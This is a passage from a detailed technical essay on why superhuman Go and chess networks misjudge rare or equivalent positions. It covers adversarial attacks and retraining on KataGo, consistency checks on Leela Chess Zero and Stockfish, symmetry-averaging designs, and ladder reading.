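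The rare positions were also easier. They tend to come late in the game, when few continuations remain, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank. The networks' performance therefore depended more on how familiar a position was than on how simple it was. Rings in Go show the same mismatch between simplicity and performance.

In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Pieces leave the board in these games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware networks learned these endings well but were worse at openings, which matter more, and the largest one's judgment of openings declined during training. Neumann and Gros note that Go games do not converge on a few endings, so there is no particular reason to expect the same decline in KataGo.

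In a separate chess experiment, transformers trained on positions drawn with equal probability solved puzzles better than transformers that saw each position as often as it occurred in human games.

These results make data scarcity a plausible cause, but they don't establish it as the cause in Go. Neumann and Gros used networks with three hidden layers and no convolution or attention, and they counted exact positions. After the opening, an exact 19×19 position almost never occurs twice, so almost every position with a ring is new to the network. How well the network handles such a position depends on how well it generalizes from similar ones, which their experiment did not measure.

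### Seeding KataGo with rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides from there, and the network learned from the results. Online players contributed positions with other kinds of rings, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The change took several hundred million training steps to show its full effect. By May 2023 KataGo's 60-block network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The adversary had won every game against the pre-seeding version, which also played without search.

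The same team then resumed training the adversary against the improved network. The new adversary moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side and won almost half its games at 4,096 visits. This exchange happened twice more, and Tseng and colleagues report the later results. The table lists only the GPU-days spent beyond an earlier adversary's training.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Extra training (GPU-days) | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
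|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | none | 1 | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | First retrained | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | First retrained | – | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023 | Second retrained | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained | – | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" (no ring) | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained | none | 4,096 | 3% |
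| May 2024 | "Gift" | none | 512 | 0% (200 games) |
| May 2024 | Third retrained | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained | – | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the second retrained adversary and the gift adversary to the training run. Both adversaries then lost nearly every game. But they had not changed, and KataGo had just trained on their positions, so these tests measure how well it learned those attacks. The third retrained adversary, which could adapt, needed only 293 GPU-days to find a ring that worked, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

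The third adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring than the earlier ones. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. The network was therefore already weak against large rings of this kind before the February additions, which did not cover them.

The third attack took little compute, but that does not prove KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second retrained adversary had progressed slowly because it trained against a long sequence of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because seeding had left fewer shapes that worked.

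People also found the seeded networks harder to beat. Pelrine, who had beaten an earlier KataGo bot almost every time, failed more than 20 times with the second retrained adversary's method before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, he then used the larger ring to beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures. Seeding made some rings much harder to exploit but left others fairly easy.

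### A blind spot without a ring

The gift attack is useful because it produces a similar failure without a ring. The victim places two stones where the adversary can capture them, as if it could then capture one stone in return. That recapture would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary has arranged the position so that capturing the two stones gives a dead group a second eye, which brings the group back to life. In one game from the website this happened twice, and the second time turned KataGo's winning position into a losing one.

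KataGo's input marks moves forbidden by superko, and the victim's gift would gain nothing even without that rule. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Gwern Branwen suggested that the attack delays the bad outcome until it is too many moves away for the network to see. Wu replied that the whole mistake takes only two or three moves, which is also why search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. Pelrine could copy the attack only against a victim without search, and his attempts against victims using 256 and 512 visits failed.

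Wu thinks the network makes this mistake because the dangerous positions are rare. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. When he changed the superko rule, the network's evaluation of the dangerous positions stayed the same. The network had apparently learned a judgement that is nearly always right, and applied it in the one case where an exceptional rule reverses the result.

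A distance limit cannot explain this mistake, because the relevant stones are close together and the input already marks the forbidden move. Double counting around a loop cannot explain it either, because there is no loop. The attack is therefore good evidence that scarce data and a simple rule can produce a blind spot in a superhuman program, even without the long chains of stones that make rings difficult.

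The drop from 91% to 0% looks like a cleaner fix than any of the ring results, but Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift adversary against the May 2024 network, so a variant of the attack might still work, as variants of the ring attack did.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new positions only after someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training a victim and an adversary in turn, beginning with the original victim and adversary. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim's win rate stopped rising. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim until it won most of its games or the round's budget ran out.

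The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves in the games against the adversary, so those games supplied about 10% of the training data. In trial runs, the network often became much weaker against a copy of its former self when 20% or more of the data came from games against the adversary, and it learned the defence more slowly when 5% or less did.

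The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but the team continued training for another 47 in the hope of reaching 100%. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games.

But the victims still lost occasional games to a player that loses to amateurs. The raw network never learned to handle even the familiar rings reliably, so the victims relied on search to correct its errors and were always vulnerable without it.

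The adversaries all used rings, but the group inside varied. The first kept a small living group there and led the victim to make an eye in the ring, and the second built a very large inner group. In rounds four to six, the adversary surrounded its own territory and let the victim invade it. The invasion cut off a small group and closed a ring around it. The seventh and eighth adversaries used kos, shapes in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

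The final victim beat the eight adversaries it had trained against but lost 59% of its games against the ninth at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The ninth adversary had never faced more than 512 visits in training. Training all nine adversaries took 26% as much computing as training the victim, with the first eight adversaries counted in both totals.

The team also trained two adversaries that had not followed the earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it discovered rings, and still ended up with a ring. It led the victim to connect parts of the ring through bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. An opponent normally can't cut a bamboo joint, because a move on one side of the gap lets the defender connect on the other. The adversary threatened to cut one anyway, and the victim connected, which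 left the whole ring open to capture on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many exposed stones.

This fresh adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the victim. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, as the page *Iterated adversarial training* also reports. The other fresh adversary, which started from the finished original and begins its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

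The defence therefore had some effect. The original adversary beat the original victim about as often at 4,096 visits as without search, while the new adversaries lost almost all their advantage when the final victim searched eight times as much. However, the new adversaries also trained for much less time than the ninth one. Progress in such training is hard to predict, and the original adversary had improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against strong search. The ninth adversary proves that such attacks still exist against the final victim.

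The defended network also lost 66% of its games to the original victim when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The team had switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to simplify the work, so the loss of strength may not come from training on rings.

### What quick learning rules out

Each victim learned to beat the latest ring attack within days of computing, with no change to its design. The original victim's training had taken more than 21,000 GPU-days, so a correction after only 14 GPU-days suggests that the network can compute the right answer for rings. At least for the rings the adversary had set up, training found weights that worked.

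This result is still compatible with a weaker limit on what the network can express. A network without a general method could memorise dangerous patterns of stones, but it would then fail on new ones. The larger ring that beat the May 2024 network is also consistent with a limit on how far the network can follow a chain of stones. But the ninth adversary used a small diamond and square to beat a victim that had trained against many other rings, so ring size cannot be the whole problem.

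A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had proposed a way for architecture and self-play to combine. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in the top left corner. The adversary would then move to another corner, the network would adapt and forget the first, and the cycle would continue around the board forever. The shift from the corner to the side in 2023 looks a little like this.

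Later victims still beat the earlier adversaries, so the nine rounds show no such forgetting. This may be only because the old games stayed in the victim's training set throughout, which the team had not planned. But nine rounds did not exhaust the new variations of the attack.

### Why one ring does not teach the next

When the first attack appeared, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, asked whether Go networks would have the same problem as image classifiers. Training a classifier on deliberately misleading images protects it against those patterns, but it remains vulnerable to slightly different ones. The poster hoped Go would be easier because each known attack matched a clear concept that a network could learn, and once the network understood the concept roughly, search could make up for what it had missed.

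The results resemble those for image classifiers more than the poster hoped. The adversaries' variations look almost the same to people. The victim can defend against all of the ring attacks by capturing the inner group before it loses the ring, and a player who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat the others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next.

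This poor generalization is the best evidence for a learning bias. If the network had learned to count the liberties or eyes of a closed group correctly, the shape of the group inside would matter little. Instead, it seems to have added exceptions to its old rule for the rings it had seen. These exceptions fit the training games, so training did not push the network to replace them with a general method that is harder to learn.

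Wu replies that rings which look alike to a person can lead to very different fights. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, he lists about ten ways they vary. If each had only two possibilities and all combinations could occur, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ring, and nine adversaries could cover only a few of them. He adds that professionals who have studied capturing races all their lives still find many ordinary ones difficult.

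His argument explains why a handful of attacks is a small sample. But the number of kinds matters only if the network has to learn each kind more or less separately, which is the weakness his argument is meant to explain.

Human players say that the variations are equally easy once someone has explained the trick, but they can count slowly and check their answer, while a network without search gets one pass. A fairer test would train the network on hundreds of kinds of ring and hold some other kinds back for testing. If errors on the held-back kinds fell steadily as the training set grew more varied, scarcity of examples would be the larger part of the problem. If those errors stayed high while errors on the trained kinds fell to zero, the architecture's bias would be the larger part.

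### Was the dose too small?

Initially, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from ring positions, whereas about 14% of its games start from rare positions of all kinds. After two months, Wu observed that predictions on rings were still improving with each new network, and that some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. The networks may simply have needed more ring games.

The nine-round experiment doesn't settle this, even though it used 18% ring games, more than 200 times the initial share, because it was far shorter. KataGo's main run used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024, and 0.3% of that is 55 GPU-days. The victim's nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, and 18% of that is 51. If ring games take about as much compute as others, both networks had roughly the same exposure to rings, well under 1% of their whole training. Neither experiment shows what ten or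 a hundred times as much exposure would do.

Training for a narrow goal can use a much larger share of such positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier KataGo run at the trading firm, meant to solve Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously hard problem from an old Japanese collection. About 70% of the run's self-play games started from the problem, most of them from variations that people or the program had already tried. The other 30% were ordinary games, which kept the network effective at normal Go. The developers chose the variations partly because they weren't sure a program could learn the problem, since large fights and unusual shapes were known weaknesses.

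A general-purpose program cannot devote that much of its training to rings without losing strength elsewhere, and the trial runs before the nine rounds suggest that the losses can begin at around 20% of the data. More games of the same kind might not help either. The first defended victim stopped improving after 14 GPU-days against one adversary, so it had already learned most of what it could from that adversary's games.

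Variety is probably the scarcer resource. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, but that finding the attacks takes too much compute. In their experiment, the later adversaries often got stuck or ran out of compute, so the victim trained for some rounds against weak opponents. A way to produce many different rings with less compute, either by training adversaries or by constructing positions with a program, would test Wu's explanation more directly than another round of the same adversarial training.

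### Larger networks since May 2024

The May 2024 victim has 18 nested blocks. KataGo released its first network with 28 nested blocks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their modified code. KataGo's update log lists larger convolutional networks since then, including one with 40 nested blocks that the main run began to use for self-play in April 2026.

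No one appears to have published an attack on any of these larger networks. Researchers could start by running the third retrained adversary unchanged against the 28-block and 40-block networks, which would take little compute. A low win rate would be only weak evidence that the networks are robust until the adversary had also trained against them, since every earlier KataGo network that shut out an old adversary lost to a retrained one. Comparing two new networks of different sizes, trained on the same games with the same ring positions, would separate the effect of size from the effect of two more years of seeding.

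## Equivalent positions that a network judges differently

Training an adversary to find one misjudged ring takes hundreds of GPU-days. Comparing a network's ratings of equivalent positions takes less computation. If two positions must have the same value and the network rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong, and we don't need to know which one to detect the mistake. The pairs of boards that differ by a stone or two, one with a closed ring and one without, tested networks in this way. Other kinds of equivalent position have no rings, so they can show whether networks misjudge equivalent positions more generally.

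### Three kinds of equivalence

A square board has eight symmetries: four rotations, counting no turn as one, and their mirror images. The rules of Go are the same in every direction, so a rotated position has the same winner, and its best move is the old best move, rotated. For any symmetry g, a perfect network would satisfy

v(g·s) = v(s) and p(g·a | g·s) = p(a | s)

Here s is the position, a is a move, v is the value output and p is the policy output. When the board is rotated or reflected, the value should stay the same (invariance) and the policy should rotate or reflect with the board (equivariance). Chess has fewer symmetries because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king started. Only positions with neither pawns nor castling rights keep all eight.

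Two positions are also equivalent if the same stones were played in a different order. The only exception in Go comes from the rule against repeating an earlier position. The last kind of equivalence comes from adding a stone that changes nothing, such as one inside an area the opponent already controls, where it will die.

The usual designs guarantee very little of this:

| Change to the position | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
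|---|---|---|
| Shifting a pattern across the board | Same channels, shifted, until the edge comes within reach | No guarantee |
| Rotating or reflecting the board | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Reordering the moves | Same output only if the input omits recent moves | Same output only if the input omits recent moves |
| Adding a meaningless stone | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Convolution uses the same weights at every point, so a shifted pattern produces the same channels in a new place, except near the edge, where part of the window lies off the board. This exception is useful in most games, because a shifted position is usually not equivalent to the original. *Switchable Lightweight Anti-symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (2023) gives an example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The same local pattern can appear in 156 places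 on the board, and whether Black can stop White from winning depends on the place.

Rotation is different, because a convolutional layer has separate weights for the left and right neighbours. Turning the board leaves a single layer's result unchanged only if the four side weights are equal and the four diagonal weights are equal, which leaves three free weights instead of nine. Ordinary training doesn't impose this. A vision transformer doesn't guarantee it either, because it labels each patch with its position. The Go transformer described earlier also divides the board unevenly. Its added column of zeros puts the two outermost columns on one side in the same patch but splits the two on the other side between patches.

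Many programs take in recent moves as well as the current board, so two games that reach the same board through different move orders can give the network different inputs. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, received the last eight board positions (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*).

### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues tested the last kind of equivalence on 99 recorded Go games. Nineteen were AlphaGo Zero self-play games, and the rest came from matches between programs, matches between a program and human champions, and tournament finals between professionals. To a position from one of these games, they added either one stone and a pass or one stone of each colour, so the same player was still to move.

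The researchers used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits, which they called the examiner, to check that the added stones changed nothing. A stone counted as meaningless if it moved the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The estimate for the altered position also had to stay within 10 points of the original. Because the examiner might miss the right move on the altered board, the researchers made it also evaluate the move it had ranked highest on the original board and kept the better of the two estimates. They allowed added stones only where the territory was nearly settled, because people can check stones there quickly.

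A value attack succeeded if the target program's estimate was within 15 points of the examiner's on the original board but at least 50 points off on the altered one. A policy attack succeeded if the target chose a good move on the original board but switched to one that lost at least 50 points on the altered board. The original move had to be good on both boards, and the new move had to be bad on both.

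Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many to check with an 800-visit search. The researchers sped this up in two ways. They worked backwards from the end of the game, because a move that still gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, and the search could rule it out at the earlier positions without testing it again. They also skipped most altered positions after a single evaluation by the target. If v is the target's estimate, V the examiner's, s the original position and s′ the altered one, a successful value attack requires

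|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already computed V(s), so any altered position with a smaller difference needs no further search. This removed more than 99% of the candidates, and the whole method was usually over 100 times faster than checking every candidate.

The researchers attacked the networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the academic program CGI, all running without search. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one successful attack.

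| Program, without search | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

These rates count a game as a failure if even one of its hundreds of thousands of candidate positions produces an error, so a network could handle nearly every extra stone correctly and still fail in every game. The number of evaluations needed to find an error is more informative. Finding a wrong estimate took about 40 evaluations on average for CGI, 6,000 for KataGo and 37,500 for Leela Zero, which is much weaker than KataGo. Playing strength therefore didn't predict how reliable the estimates were, although it was hardest to make KataGo choose a bad move.

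Search helped, but only gradually. The researchers gave KataGo up to 50 visits on the 19 AlphaGo Zero games:

| KataGo's visits | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

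Of 19 games, 58% is 11 and 68% is 13. A very small search made KataGo's moves slightly worse than the raw network's, because the search relied on the network's misleading suggestions. The published success rates stop at 50 visits, but one of the team's examples misled a search of 100 visits. The falling rates suggest that a search of several thousand visits would correct most of these mistakes, but the cyclic attack won most games even against a victim using ten million visits.

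Three amateurs, ranked between 2 kyu and 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They recognised every wrong move by a network without search as a losing move, but only 70% of the wrong moves made with search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

In one example, KataGo with 50 visits chose a move on the bottom edge that killed a group of white stones. With two irrelevant stones added, one at the top of the board and one at the bottom, it instead moved to save four of its own stones and gave up a much larger gain.

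The attack also changes the move history, because the added stones become the latest moves in the input. A one-stone attack includes a pass, which strong players rarely make in the middle of a game. Lan and colleagues noticed that many policy attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the last move. In the example above, the raw network found the right move again when its input marked a nearby white move as the latest. Relying on the last move works well in ordinary games, where that move usually has a purpose.

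One way to reduce this effect is to average the network's policy over two versions of the position that differ in the order of the recent moves. On the AlphaGo Zero games, this lowered the success of policy attacks on the raw network from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Move order therefore explains part of the problem, but the remaining failures may come from the stones themselves or from parts of the history that the reordering didn't change. Running the attack on a network that never receives the move history would separate these causes.

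The method would miss most rings because it doesn't count an attack if the examiner, KataGo's network with 800 visits, also misjudges the altered position. Unlike the cyclic adversary, it also gives an opponent no way to reach the bad positions it finds.

The researchers repeated the test on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. A small program of an older type, which had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target network, could confirm serious mistakes in 10 of 20 games. The weakness therefore isn't specific to capturing races or to Go's scoring.

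### Consistency checks in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, needed no examiner, because the rules of chess alone guarantee most of their equivalences. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each evaluation used 400 visits. They made four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same value before and after it.
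- Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling rights should change nothing.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, should change nothing from the point of view of the player to move.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave its evaluation about the same.

The first, third and fourth checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the researchers randomly generated 200,000 for the second check, each with eight pieces. They recorded the largest difference between each board and its seven transformed copies.

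| Check | Difference above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In one master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to zero after Leela's own recommended move, which allowed a mating attack. The positions used to test rotations were artificial and unlike those in Leela's training games, and taking the largest of several differences also raises the failure rate, so the higher rate for rotations does not mean that symmetry is the hardest check for Leela.

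More search reduced the errors slowly. On the recommended-move check, 3.2% of evaluations differed by more than 0.5 without search, compared with 0.07% at 100 visits and less than 0.01% at 3,200. Raising the search from 400 to 3,200 visits cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference.

Fluri and colleagues found more large failures by searching for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the biggest inconsistencies and combines and alters them. At 1,600 visits, the search found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random positions.

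In a comment on the researchers' post *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, a chess player objected that Leela may not be superhuman with so few visits. The player had found that one winning move appeared in both mirrored versions of a position after about 12,000 visits, which take only a few seconds. The researchers cited an outside estimate of about 3,000 Elo for a 2021 version of Leela at 100 visits, and the player later accepted that the tested settings were almost certainly superhuman. Search time still matters in practice, because a match program would search long enough to correct many of these errors.

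Stockfish, a chess engine that uses a different kind of search, also failed all four checks, both with its small neural network and with an older evaluation function that experts wrote by hand. The hand-written version gave differences above 0.5 on 0.4% of the rotated and reflected boards. This kind of inconsistency can therefore arise without a neural network, since a search that stops early can examine different lines of play on a board and its rotated or reflected copy.

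*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) summarises later work on Stockfish. One group used more than 40,000 positions and found deviations on every equivalence it tested. A second group reproduced the deviations at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but found the engine much more consistent with deeper searches and realistic positions. This group also reported, for each position, a depth beyond which the deviations disappeared.

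Hu and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models from late 2025, which read chess positions as text. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees and counted a model as consistent if its two evaluations differed by no more than three pawns' worth. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of the pairs. Many answers wrongly declared the rotated board illegal, often because the model counted two kings of one colour. Rotation reverses the order of the text, and the model has to work out the geometry itself. However, the positions were also unusual because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then deleting the pawns.

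### Averaging, augmenting and building symmetry in

Rotations and reflections have an exact remedy. Let the network evaluate all eight versions of a position and average the results:

v̄(s) = (1/8) · Σ v(g·s)

The sum runs over the eight symmetries g. Rotating s only changes the order of the eight terms, so the average is the same for every orientation. For the policy, the program must also map each suggested move back to the original orientation before averaging. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program that does this with a policy learned from 53,000 professional games. Its developers credit the averaging with better opening play, because equivalent games can start in different corners.

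Averaging over all eight orientations takes eight evaluations instead of one. By the KataGo developers' estimate of how speed affects playing strength, that slowdown would lose 450 to 750 Elo points, so averaging would have to improve the network's evaluations enough to make up for it. AlphaGo Zero instead picked one of the eight orientations at random for each evaluation, so that the differences partly cancelled out over a search. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), dropped this step and no longer added rotated copies to the training data. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, and the other two games don't have Go's symmetries.

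Adding rotated copies to the training data, known as data augmentation, requires no extra computation when the program plays. It makes the network more likely to treat the copies alike but doesn't guarantee it. A user of the Online Go Server described a small example in *Minor AI Bug*. On an opening board that looked the same after reflection, the server's analysis rated one move at −0.4 and its mirror image at −0.3. Such differences are harmless, but they show that the network hasn't learned the symmetry exactly.

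*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes using both remedies. Its networks average over symmetric versions of a position in Connect Four and Hex, but train on a randomly rotated or reflected copy of each example in Othello and 9×9 Go. Comparing results across these games can't show which remedy works better, because the games themselves differ.

A third option is to build the symmetry into the layers, and *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll, 2020) describes a general way to do this. The network keeps one copy of its channels for each symmetry. Each layer runs once per symmetry with the same weights, on a turned board with the copies in a matching order. Turning the input then only turns and reorders the copies, and a last step combines them so that the move turns with the board. Unlike the three-weight window, this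 keeps the difference between left and right, which a network needs to follow a chain of stones.

Carroll tested the design on checkers. A checkers program can always show the network the board from the side of the player to move, so the only remaining symmetry is a left-right reflection. The networks learned to predict human moves from 22,000 tournament games with nearly a million positions. At every size, the symmetric network predicted moves better than an ordinary convolutional network with a similar number of weights, and it overfitted slightly less. The experiment didn't measure playing strength. The computation required grows with the number of symmetries, so it would be greater in Go, which has eight symmetries and which Carroll didn't test.

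### Which failures a design can remove

The architecture allows symmetry failures, and a different architecture can rule them out. They aren't architectural in the strong sense, though, because an ordinary network could still learn to treat all eight orientations alike. The chess results suggest that unfamiliar positions make the inconsistencies much worse, so the training data may also be a cause.

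A network that judges equivalent positions the same way can still be wrong about all of them. If it overrates a doomed ring in all eight orientations, the average of those eight evaluations is also too high. With built-in symmetry, a correction for one corner would at least apply to the other three, so an adversary could not avoid it by changing corners. But the 2023 adversary moved its ring from the corner to the middle of one side, and no rotation or reflection maps a corner to the middle of a side.

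A designer can also remove the dependence on move order by leaving recent moves out of the input, apart from what the repetition rule requires. The network would then lose a useful hint about where the fight is. None of the tests above measured how much this would weaken its play.

Meaningless stones are harder to handle than the eight symmetries, which can be listed without evaluating a position. Whether a stone is meaningless depends on everything around it, and Lan and colleagues needed an 800-visit search to decide. A stone that dies inside one player's territory might save a group if it stood one point to the side. A layer that ignored all meaningless stones would therefore need the result of an evaluation that the network hasn't done yet. A program could clear dead stones from areas that it can prove are safe, but much of the territory in the middle of a game isn't provably safe.

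Built-in symmetry might still help a little. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers with layers that respect rotations and changes of scale resisted small changes designed to mislead them better than ordinary classifiers did, without any training on such changes. But their theory covers only changes along the symmetry, which an extra stone is not, and they say the network remains sensitive to other changes.

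That leaves training as the main remedy for errors caused by meaningless stones. Lan and colleagues suggest adding the positions they found to a program's training data. Self-play between strong players contains few wasted moves, so a shortage of examples is a plausible cause, and the reliance on the last move looks like a shortcut that did no harm in those games. But training against the cyclic attack left programs vulnerable to other rings, and training on meaningless stones could leave similar gaps. All four programs that the team attacked on the full board were convolutional, so the results don't show whether attention would make a difference. Running the same search on KataGo's newer transformers would be an easy first test.

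## Ladders and Nim

Rings are rare in training games, so scarce data and a faulty design could each explain many of the same mistakes. Failures with ladders and Nim make it easier to separate these causes, because ladders are common in Go games and a program can visit a large share of Nim positions in training. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, and Nim is a much simpler game than Go, with a short formula that gives the right answer for every position.

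### A forced chase

A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. In a ladder, the attacker plays one atari after another. The defender extends the group by one stone, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills the one that will leave the group with only two liberties after its next extension. The group zigzags diagonally across the board between two walls of enemy stones. Each diagonal step takes two extensions and two ataris, so a twelve-step ladder takes 48 moves.

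The group runs out of room at the edge of the board, and the attacker captures it. But if one of the defender's stones lies in the path, the group connects to it, gains a third liberty and escapes, leaving the attacker's walls full of weak points. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker, and one near a corner can decide a fight near the opposite corner.

A convolutional network could in principle read a ladder much as it could follow a group by flood fill. One channel would mark the points from which a running group escapes. A point would be marked if it held a ladder breaker, or if the next point on the diagonal was marked and no attacking stone stood in the way. This takes one layer per diagonal step, so about 18 layers would be enough for the longest ladder with an otherwise clear path. Stones beside the path complicate the rule, but a network with 40 layers or more should have enough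 depth to follow a ladder across the board.

Search could also read the ladder, but following its 48 moves takes at least 48 visits down a single line. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* (2018), one player argues that the chance of winning is undefined in the middle of a ladder until someone has read it to the end. Another replies that people search almost entirely depth first, following one line as far as it goes, which suits ladders. AlphaZero-style search is not depth first, and it drops the line if the network rates the early positions badly.

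### Ladders in self-play

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes Facebook's open copy of AlphaZero, contains the most careful study of ladders during training. The main network has 20 blocks, or 40 convolutional layers, and was trained on about 20 million self-play games. A slightly weaker prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. In some of those games, the prototype's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, partly because of ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

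To measure the weakness, the researchers collected 100 games with difficult ladders from a public server where the prototype had played. They tested versions of the main network saved throughout training on the decisive position from each game, along with its rotations and reflections. The network made fewer and fewer mistakes while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed the same, but it got worse after each cut in the rate and then recovered. Late in training, it still made mistakes with 1,600 visits a move and, less often, with 6,400.

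Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise specific situations instead. The unstable results fit this explanation, since a network that had learned the general rule should not lose it so easily. But the program's overall strength also varied a lot during training, so some of the instability may be unrelated to ladders. Facebook AI (2019) states that the system, like AlphaZero, never fully mastered ladders.

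Players noticed a more specific error in early versions of Leela Zero. According to a post in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), the networks seemed to have learned that a stone on the ladder's diagonal is a breaker, but did not check whether the stone broke the ladder. This simple rule is often right, like the one Wu proposed for liberties. Another player in the thread blamed the shallow network's short range, because the ladder was about eight spaces long and only just within reach.

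Larger networks may have done better. The forum post *How LZ reads out ladders* describes 28 tests of Leela Zero. The 20-block network could not judge the whole board accurately, whereas the 40-block network seemed to get the ladder right without any search. The poster wondered whether a bigger network would be enough, but warned that this was only one position. If the result held in general, ladders would differ from rings, because the KataGo network that lost to the cyclic attack also had 40 blocks.

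Leela Zero has some internal mechanism for ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, by Haoxing Du and others, found that a very small set of the network's components is causally responsible for its judgement of ladders. This mechanism could still compute only a rough rule. A commenter on the study cites positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognise that a large group is in atari, and concludes that such networks learn no general algorithm, only "heuristics on top of heuristics".

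### Solving the ladder outside the network

Wu avoided this problem in KataGo by having an ordinary program read out the ladders before the network runs. He lists four input channels for the results. Three mark the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder now, one turn ago and two turns ago. The fourth marks moves that would catch an enemy group in a ladder. The search evaluates each new position with fresh inputs, so the network does not have to predict the outcome of a ladder from the stones alone.

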